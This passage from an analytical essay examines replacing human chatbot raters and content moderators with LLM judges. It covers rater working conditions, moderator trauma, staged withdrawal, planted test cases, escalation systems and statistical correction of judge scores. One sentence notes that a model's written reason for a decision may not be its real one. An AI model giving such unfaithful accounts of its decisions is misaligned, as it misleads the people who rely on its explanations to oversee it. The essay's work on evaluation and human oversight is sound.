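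Chatbot raters describe similar pressure. One of Google's contracted raters, interviewed by the Guardian, had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes (*The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, 2025). Guidelines for Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, told contractors that they didn't need to do "a rigorous fact check", according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. One training example concerned the dose of a blood pressure drug. Raters who skipped a rigorous check were working within their instructions.

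Quality control can discourage dissent too. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists the choices designers face, including whether to drop annotators who give too many unexpected responses and whether to check labels against the designers' own. Both are sensible ways to catch careless workers, but they give a rater who knows about them a good reason to choose the expected answer on an item that deserves an unusual one. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) points out that Anthropic's 2022 project, whose workers sent in the bug reports, did not filter workers by agreement.

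Outsourcing further separates raters from the people who could use what they know. Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors, by one estimate in The Nation (2025). Some of its raters complained to the Guardian that they worked in silos, according to Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*. Raters may also keep improvements to themselves if they expect to lose by sharing them. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* reports an allegation that raters were training the system that could replace them.

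Odongo reports that confidentiality agreements in Kenya stopped moderators from discussing their work even with family, and that Sama told staff to refer journalists' questions to a manager without answering them. Moderators reportedly had no transparent process for raising safety concerns. In *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, Muthoni reports a worker's accusation that anyone who failed to comply was dismissed. These are largely claims by people suing the companies, and Sama did not respond to Odongo's questions. In Spain, a union is asking a court to cancel 2,062 redundancies among Meta's outsourced moderators, which it calls retaliation. The contractor, Telus, says its contract with Meta had ended, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026).

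Some employers work differently. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a vendor, Translated, whose annotators can contact a human representative and appeal against bad reviews. This protects annotators who disagree, but it isn't the same as being able to contact whoever writes the guidelines.

A company that sets 50-second targets and gives its raters no one to write to might compare them with a model and correctly conclude that it would lose little by replacing them. But the result would depend on how the company managed its raters as much as on the raters themselves, and it could have got more from the same people by giving them time and someone to write to.

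### Harm to moderators

Protecting moderators' mental health is another reason to automate, besides cost. In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. Almost a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress, and a third had scores associated with clinical depression. Moderators who saw distressing material every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. This suggests that the material caused the distress, though a single survey can't prove it. However, half of those who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved.

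The Kenyan evidence is much grimmer. *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024) reports that 144 of the 185 people in a legal claim volunteered for psychological assessment. The head of mental health services at a Nairobi hospital classed 81% of them as having severe post-traumatic stress disorder, and blamed daily exposure to videos of murder, suicide and child abuse. People who join a lawsuit and volunteer for assessment are likely to be worse off than their colleagues, so the 81% figure can't be applied to moderators in general. Meta declined to comment on the reports, but said its contracts with outside firms set expectations for counselling and that moderators could blur graphic images.

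Automation reduces this harm only if people see less of the material. If software filters out the spam and leaves moderators the worst tenth of the queue, fewer people suffer, but each of them may see distressing posts all day. The exposure can also move to other jobs. *When Testing AI Tests Us* warns that people who test models for weaknesses by provoking them into producing harmful content face risks similar to those of moderators.

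### The case for replacement

These conditions are the basis of the strongest argument for replacing raters with a model. A model applies the same instructions to the last post as to the first and doesn't tire in the seventh batch. It can reread the full guidelines for every item, which nobody can do in 50 seconds. It can write a reason for each decision, so a policy team can search a million explanations for the word "unclear". People no longer have to watch footage of a murder to label it. A model can also start work immediately in languages for which a platform had two reviewers or none.

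Some of these advantages need qualifying. GPT-5, the best model that Abdulmumin and colleagues tested on the Setswana tweets, scored only 62 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. A model's written reason may not be the real one, as the Oversight Board warned about refusals, though a hurried crowdworker usually leaves no reason.

The case is most convincing for applying established norms, where models often match people and tire less. It also partly answers the worry about unforeseen cases. A model required to comment on anything odd could well flag more than a moderator with a 50-second target, provided that someone reads the comments. Software can also detect drift, though people have often had to suggest where to look.

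Consistency doesn't help raters make different mistakes from the policy. A rater who gives inconsistent answers on a third of the pairs is a poor judge of any one pair, but those errors probably have little to do with the policy's. This advantage shrinks as more raters consult chatbots or start from a model's suggestion.

The case for replacement also leaves open who will revise a bad guideline or pass on a warning. Many raters had no way to do either at work. Some did so anyway and suffered considerably for it. Much of what the public knows about the 50-second target comes from moderators who went to court despite their confidentiality agreements.

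## How can the unstated jobs be listed and reassigned before the raters go?

Suppose an energy supplier has a chatbot that gives customers 100,000 answers a week about their bills. Twelve raters read a random 6,000 of these and pass or fail each one. The company wants an LLM judge to do this instead. The company can easily hand over the stated job, because the instructions describe it. To find the unstated jobs, it has to look at what the raters do while they are still there.

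A sensible procedure has six steps: interview and watch the raters, read what they have reported, trace past incidents, run the AI judge alongside them, plant test cases, and withdraw people in stages. Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure. Researchers have often run AI judges alongside people, and some have planted faults to see who finds them. The interviews, incident tracing and gradual withdrawal come from other kinds of skilled or dangerous work, so the argument for using them here is mostly by analogy.

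### Finding out what the raters do

If the company asks raters to describe their job, they will probably repeat the guidelines. Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview and observation methods meant to uncover what skilled people notice and decide without putting it into words. In a common version, an interviewer asks someone to recall one difficult case and goes back over it with them several times, asking what they saw first, what made them stop, and what a new colleague would have done.

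One of the raters might remember a customer who asked for more time to pay and mentioned a dialysis machine at home. The chatbot explained the payment plans correctly, but the rater failed the answer because losing power could kill this customer. The rater also asked the team leader whether the company kept a list of such customers. From this account, the interviewer learns what the rater noticed, what the rater did about it, and who was able to act. The label records only that the answer failed.

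Watching raters work can reveal tasks they wouldn't think to mention. For example, a rater may keep the current price list open in another window and check every figure against it, although the instructions don't require this.

The interviews by Szymanski and colleagues offer a practical format, although their aim wasn't to replace raters. Each participant worked through three requests in an hour and a half, spending about ten minutes writing criteria and fifteen reading answers. Participants used software to attach their criteria to particular passages, so the researchers could see which words had prompted a new criterion. The energy supplier could do the same with answers that its raters had found difficult.

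Raters who expect to lose their jobs have a reason to exaggerate what they do, or to say nothing. The company can compare the interviews with a second source of evidence, the skips, comments, questions and escalations that raters have recorded besides their labels. What these led to matters more than how many there were. Of 240 comments in six months, 200 might be about slow software, while nine might have led to a change in the guidelines. An empty comment box is harder to interpret, because the raters may have noticed nothing, or nobody may have told them that someone reads the comments.

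In the third step, the company traces each of its last ten incidents back to the first person who noticed it, and records what they saw, whom they told, and how long it took before somebody acted. Accident investigators also work backwards like this. OpenAI's account of the goblins comes close, since it records that a safety researcher had seen a few of them before anyone counted. The method is biased towards people who write things down, and it can't include incidents that nobody has noticed yet.

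### Running the judge beside the raters

For several weeks, the judge and the raters score the same answers. Neither sees the other's verdicts, because people tend to accept a machine's suggestion. The company could then apply the Alternative Annotator Test or a similar check, but it will learn more by sorting the disagreements by type of request. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) cites a study in which experts and a model rated empathic communication on 21 dimensions. Their agreement, measured by a weighted kappa, ranged from 0.17 on one dimension to 0.86 on another. An average over all 21 would be little help in deciding which ratings to hand over.

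A third person, who doesn't know which verdict came from the judge, should then decide each disputed case. Sometimes the rater was careless, and sometimes the judge missed something. In other cases both verdicts are reasonable because the guidelines don't cover the request, and these need to go to whoever writes the guidelines. The company should also reread some answers that the judge and the raters agreed on, because if both were working from last year's prices, they will have passed the same wrong answers.

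### Planting unforeseen cases and slow changes

The fifth step resembles a practice in airport security. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that screeners become less likely to spot bombs and guns because real ones are so rare in baggage. Many airports therefore use software that adds a fictional threat to the X-ray image of a real bag. This gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get and lets the airport measure how well they detect threats. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a screener whose monthly results fall below a set standard must attend remedial training.

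The energy supplier could plant 30 strange requests every quarter, each with an answer that looks fine but isn't. Whoever wrote the judge's prompt shouldn't write them, since that person will mostly think of cases the prompt covers. Staff who answer the phones or handle complaints will know better ones. Each case can be used only once, because after someone adds it to the prompt or discusses it in a meeting, it is no longer unforeseen.

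To test whether anyone notices drift, the company could build a version of the chatbot that wrongly promises to call the customer back. It would do this in 1% of answers in the first week, then 2%, 4% and 8% in the weeks after. The answers should go only to the raters and the judge, so that no real customer waits for a call.

The raters should take both tests before the judge does. If they catch only 12 of the 30 strange cases, the judge has a much lower standard to meet than the company may have assumed. Even a good result covers only cases that somebody imagined and planted. Airport software has the same limit, since it can only add threats from a library of recorded images.

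### Why the people who remain lose skill

Companies often plan to keep a few people to watch the automated system and step in when it fails. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this is harder than it sounds, drawing on industrial plants and aircraft, where a computer controls the process and a human operator takes over in an emergency. A designer who distrusts the operator automates as much as possible, leaving the operator an arbitrary set of tasks that the designer couldn't work out how to automate.

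Those tasks need more skill than the old job did, and the operator gets less practice. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they build it up by acting and seeing the result. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore perform like a novice when something goes wrong. The first operators to become monitors knew how to run the plant by hand, but Bainbridge points out that their successors won't have that experience.

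Operators also need a feel for how the process is running that day. Some came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it. A rater who has read 500 answers this week has a similar feel for the chatbot, and can tell that it has become wordier. A supervisor who opens a single escalated conversation has to judge it without that background.

Watching for rare faults doesn't work well either. Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

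Automatic control can also "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until it is too large to control. This could easily happen at the energy supplier if its software discards any answer the judge fails and asks the chatbot for another. Customers would keep getting answers that pass, even if the share of discarded first attempts climbed from 3% to 20%, so someone has to track the discards as well as the final answers.

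Medicine provides a little direct evidence of lost skill. In colonoscopy, software can point out growths that a doctor might overlook. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study that had directly measured how doctors' unaided performance changes. In that study, nineteen experienced doctors in Poland found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of unassisted procedures in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% of those in the three months afterwards. Because the procedures weren't randomly assigned, differences in patients or season may explain some of the drop. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which reports a prospective trial on the same question, describes the evidence as still scarce.

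Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or, if that isn't feasible, giving them practice on a simulator. Raters can easily get hands-on practice by scoring a batch of answers each day before seeing the AI judge's scores.

### Withdrawing people in stages

The energy supplier could begin with eight weeks in which the judge scores answers but its verdicts have no effect. In the next stage, the judge alone scores routine questions about due dates and meter readings, provided it did well on them, and the raters score everything else. After that, three raters stay on to score 600 random answers a week, along with the types of request the judge handles badly. The company should move from one stage to the next only after it has updated the chatbot at least once and run a round of planted cases, so that it also tests the arrangement when something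 changes or goes wrong.

The company should also be able to reverse each stage. It should write down in advance which result would bring raters back, and name someone who can order their return without asking the team that pays for it. Trained raters also need to be available. Facebook recovered within a quarter in 2020 partly because its reviewers were still employed. A contract that lets the supplier recall trained raters within two weeks costs money every month, and a manager who looks only at the judge's agreement rate will be tempted to cancel it.

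When people read fewer answers, they see rare cases less often. Suppose a customer on medical equipment appears in one answer in 50,000. Twelve raters reading a total of 6,000 answers a week would see such a case about every eight weeks. Three raters reading a total of 600 would see one about every 19 months, and by then they may have forgotten what they learned from the last one. Planted cases can therefore also give raters practice.

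This schedule is an illustration. Bainbridge gives reasons to keep people in practice, but doesn't compare a gradual withdrawal with a sudden one.

### One team's inventory

The company can put the results of the six steps into a single table. The entries below are invented.

| Unstated job | Evidence that raters do it | New owner | Test | Signal for bringing people back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing unforeseen cases | Three comments in six months about customers on medical equipment | A support specialist who reads every answer the judge marks as unusual | 30 planted cases each quarter | The new arrangement misses seven or more |
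| Supplying and revising norms | Nine guideline changes that began with a rater's question | A policy editor, working with the three remaining raters | A contradiction planted in a draft of the guidelines | Nobody reports it within two weeks |
| Noticing drift | A message that the chatbot had started promising callbacks | An engineer who compares 200 answers from each version | A test version that promises callbacks more often each week | The rate reaches 8% before anyone reports it |
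| Making different mistakes from the chatbot | 25 wrong prices that the raters caught and the judge passed | A program that recalculates every price, plus the three raters | Those 25 answers and 25 new ones | They miss more than five of the 50 |
| Carrying appeals and warnings | Eleven messages to the team leader, six of which led to a change | A duty manager who can stop a release | A test complaint sent without notice | No decision within one working day |

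The evidence column may be empty for some jobs. If no rater has ever reported a change in the chatbot, the company loses no such reports by replacing the raters, though it may still want someone to start making them.

The threshold for calling people back should be calculated, because one that is too strict will keep calling them back for no reason. An arrangement that catches 90% of strange cases will miss three out of 30 on average, but by chance it will miss four or more in about one of every three calendar quarters. It will miss seven or more only about 3% of the time, while an arrangement that catches 60% will miss at least seven 98% of the time. Seven misses is therefore a reasonable threshold for telling the two apart with 30 cases.

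The people who take over these jobs also need enough time to do them. If the judge marks 1% of the chatbot's answers as unusual, the support specialist has 1,000 to read each week, which takes about 17 hours at a minute each. At 5%, the reading would take 83 hours, and the specialist would presumably start skimming.

### Sending chosen items to people

A company that keeps only a few people may want to send them the items most likely to need human review. Bachar, Levi and colleagues built a system that does this for content moderation (*LLM Performance Predictors*, 2026). Most of the researchers work for a company called Zefr.

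A language model first judges whether a post breaks a rule. Besides yes and no, it can answer that the evidence is inconclusive, for instance because a transcript is missing, or that the definition is inconclusive because the policy doesn't cover the case. A second, much simpler statistical model uses this answer, the probabilities behind it and the language model's stated confidence to estimate how likely the verdict is to be right. The system escalates verdicts whose estimated likelihood falls below a threshold.

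The two inconclusive answers are a promising way to reassign unstated jobs. Bachar and colleagues want cases with missing evidence to go to a senior reviewer, and policy gaps to prompt updated guidelines or further training. In their experiments, these answers helped predict errors, but the experiments didn't measure whether the supposed gaps were real or whether anyone fixed them. The model also used the two answers in fewer than 5% of cases.

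The system did well on text. It escalated 148 of about 900 judgments by GPT-4o mini, while the lowest-cost of the simpler confidence rules escalated 331. The published costs imply that both caught about 100 of the 150 wrong judgments. On videos in 12 languages the results were mixed, and some models gained little or nothing.

The published savings are too optimistic. Bachar and colleagues report that the new system cut the cost for GPT-4o mini from $132 under the simpler rule to $38. But their formula adds the cost of every missed error and also subtracts the cost of every error a reviewer catches, so it counts the benefit of catching an error twice. Counting only the costs of missed errors and reviews gives roughly $123 for the new system and $219 for the simpler rule. Accepting every verdict without review would cost $127, so at these prices the new system saves only about $4 compared with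 having no reviewers.

The prices explain why. If reviewers always get the answer right, a review pays for itself when

chance that the verdict is wrong > cost of a review ÷ cost of a mistake

The researchers set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of a mistake, so escalating a verdict was worthwhile only if it had at least a 64% chance of being wrong. If a mistake costs 50 times as much as a review, a 2% chance is enough to justify escalation. A wrong answer to the customer with the dialysis machine would surely cost more than 50 times as much as a review, so a company shouldn't use one threshold for every type of request.

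A reviewer also has to be able to act on the error. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes ranking items by how likely they are to be wrong, how much harm they could do, what a review costs, and whether the reviewer can act. With enough budget to review 20% of the items, this ranking did about as well as ranking by risk alone at keeping wrong answers from users. It did better on a second measure of what remained after review, but that result depended on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error reviewers could act on.

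Developers can use the same idea in training. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, had GPT-4o label pairs of answers and trained a reward model on the labels. They then ranked the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores supported GPT-4o's choice. People labelled pairs where the scores weakly supported that choice or mildly contradicted it. The researchers gave these human labels extra weight, retrained the reward model and repeated the process.

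With human labels on 6% of Anthropic's preference data, the reward model's accuracy on new pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. On summaries, human labels on 7% of the data raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Using the same number of human labels on random pairs helped only slightly. A policy trained on the resulting Anthropic labels beat the baseline 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for one trained entirely on human labels, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the judge. The human labels seem to have come from the existing datasets, so no labeller could have commented on a strange pair.

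Where the reward model strongly disagreed with GPT-4o, Xu and colleagues reversed the pair's label without asking a person. That usually makes sense, because most of these labels were probably mistakes. But it should worry anyone looking for unforeseen cases, since a pair that contradicts the rest of the data could also be the first example of one.

All such systems send people only the items on which a model has low confidence, so people never see its confident mistakes. The same is true with a judge that rarely abstains. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes a pipeline for clinical trial documents that sensibly adds a random sample. Experts review this sample as a check on the AI judge, along with the items on which the judge has low confidence.

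### People name what matters and a model looks for it

A company could instead divide the work within each item. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* criticises the two most common ways of adding people. If a person corrects the judge's scores, the judge's number influences them, and feeding their corrections back to the judge can reinforce its mistakes. Having the person score first avoids this problem, but it is difficult to reduce a long answer to a single score using a complicated rubric, and two people will often do it differently.

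The essay recommends that experts list the pieces of information a good answer to a particular request needs, which search researchers call nuggets. A language model then checks each answer for them. For the customer with the dialysis machine, a support specialist might list the register for customers who depend on medical equipment, the emergency phone number, and how to ask for more time to pay. An answer that explains only the payment plans contains one of these three nuggets, however kind and fluent it is.

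This keeps people in charge of the norms. Writing lists for 200 requests, at ten minutes each, would take them about 33 hours, and the company could reuse the lists on every later version of the chatbot until its policies change.

The essay reports no measurements of its own. In the closest results, from Krumdick and colleagues (2025) and Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026), models agreed well with people when the models had a human-written answer or the intended fix to check against.

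Like a reference answer, a list can't cover what its author didn't think of, such as advice to run the machine from a car battery. The essay describes a tool under development that links the nuggets people have already listed to the matching parts of each answer, so experts don't have to keep rereading the same points. The tool could also help experts find dangerous advice like this, because that advice would be among the parts that don't match any listed nugget.

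### Correcting the judge's scores

People can also check a random sample of the judge's work and use the errors they find to correct its overall score. Suppose the energy supplier's judge passes 92% of answers. The remaining raters score 500 random answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. They find it wrongly passed 40 of them (8%) and wrongly failed 10 (2%).

corrected pass rate = 92% − 8% + 2% = 86%

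To find the margin of error, count each wrong pass as 1, each wrong fail as −1 and every correct verdict as 0. The average is 0.06 and the variance is 0.10 − 0.06², or 0.0964. With 95% confidence, the margin is

1.96 × √(0.0964 ÷ 500) = 0.027

The corrected rate is therefore 86%, give or take 2.7 points, assuming the judge has scored enough answers that chance hardly affects its 92%.

The judge adds little to this estimate. With only the 500 human verdicts, the company would also get 86%, give or take 3.0 points. Adding the judge narrows the margin of error about as much as having people check another 125 answers would.

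This correction is the simplest version of a method called prediction-powered inference. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method to search results and validates it on a public benchmark and a live A/B test. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) used simulations to test how often the method finds a difference between two equally good systems. Across about 3.7 million simulated comparisons, corrected scores kept these false alarms at the expected rate, even when the judge had several biases at once, while uncorrected scores did not. The accompanying software requires at least 15 human labels to report a result, but that isn't a recommended sample size. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that corrected scores can become unstable when the human sample is small.

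Kim provides a formula for how many human ratings to keep. Rearranged, it is

human ratings needed = (1 − R²) ÷ (1/n − R²/N)

Here n is the number of human ratings the company would need without a judge, N is the number of items the judge scores, and R² is how well the judge's scores predict human ones, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If n is 200, R² is 0.7 and the judge scores 2,000 items, the company needs 65 human ratings. Even if the judge scored a million items, the company would need 60, because the number can't fall below n × (1 − R²).

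The company can save a little more by having people rate more of the items that the judge predicts badly. In one of Kim's examples, the judge scores 500 items of a type it predicts well (R² = 0.8) and 500 of a type it predicts badly (R² = 0.3). The cheapest plan has people rate 33 of the first type and 61 of the second, or 94 in total. A plan that puts most of the people on the first type needs 195 ratings for the same precision. In Kim's examples, the cheapest plan saved at most 12.9% compared with spreading people evenly. The company also needs some human ratings before it can start, because it has to estimate R² from a pilot study.

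### When the chatbot changes after the correction

The correction of −6 points is right for the answers people checked. Suppose a new version of the chatbot gives good answers only 70% of the time, and the judge still passes good and bad answers at the same rates as before. The judge will then pass 85.5% of all answers. Subtracting six points gives 79.5%, which is nearly ten points too high, because there are now more bad answers for the judge to pass by mistake.

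Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, avoid this problem by measuring the judge's accuracy on good and bad answers separately. (They are a different group from the Google researchers who compared RLAIF with RLHF.) In the sample of 500, the judge passed 420 of the 430 good answers, or 97.7%, and failed 30 of the 70 bad ones, or 42.9%. Their formula is

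corrected rate = (judge's pass rate + share of bad answers failed − 1) ÷ (share of good answers passed + share of bad answers failed − 1)

For the new chatbot, this gives (0.855 + 0.429 − 1) ÷ (0.977 + 0.429 − 1), or 70%, which is correct.

The formula is less precise, though. For the original chatbot, its margin of error would be about five points, compared with three for ignoring the judge, because this judge recognises bad answers so poorly. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right at least 85% of the time for this method to be more precise than using the same human labels directly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven judges on users' preferences from Chatbot Arena, and none was good enough, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini was good enough.

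Neither correction works if the chatbot starts making a new kind of mistake. Suppose the share of good answers falls to 70% entirely because of one new error that the judge always passes. The judge's pass rate stays at about 92%, and both formulas return 86 or 87%. Applying one chatbot's correction to another carries a similar risk, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also warns about. People therefore need to check a fresh sample after each major update.

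### How much can a clean sample rule out?

Suppose people check 3,000 random answers and find no serious failures. The true failure rate might still not be zero. The highest rate that is compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean sample 5% of the time:

(1 − rate)^3,000 = 0.05

The solution is almost exactly 1 in 1,000. Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives a good approximation for any large sample in which no failures are found. At 100,000 answers a week, that rate would mean 100 serious failures. The calculation also assumes that people recognise every failure they see. If they recognise only half, 3,000 checks with no failures found rule out rates above about 1 in 500.

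Customers who depend on medical equipment appear in about one in 50,000 answers, or about two a week. A random sample of 3,000 answers has a 6% chance of including at least one. To have a 95% chance of finding one, people would need to read about 150,000 answers, which would take 2,500 hours at a minute each. Even then, the reader would have to realise that a polite and accurate answer about payment plans was dangerous.

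Larger samples are therefore a poor way to look for the rarest cases. Once someone has reported one, the company can use software to search every answer for words such as "dialysis" or "oxygen" and have people read all the matches. But the company depends for the first report on customers, support staff and raters who happen to see such a case and have someone to tell.
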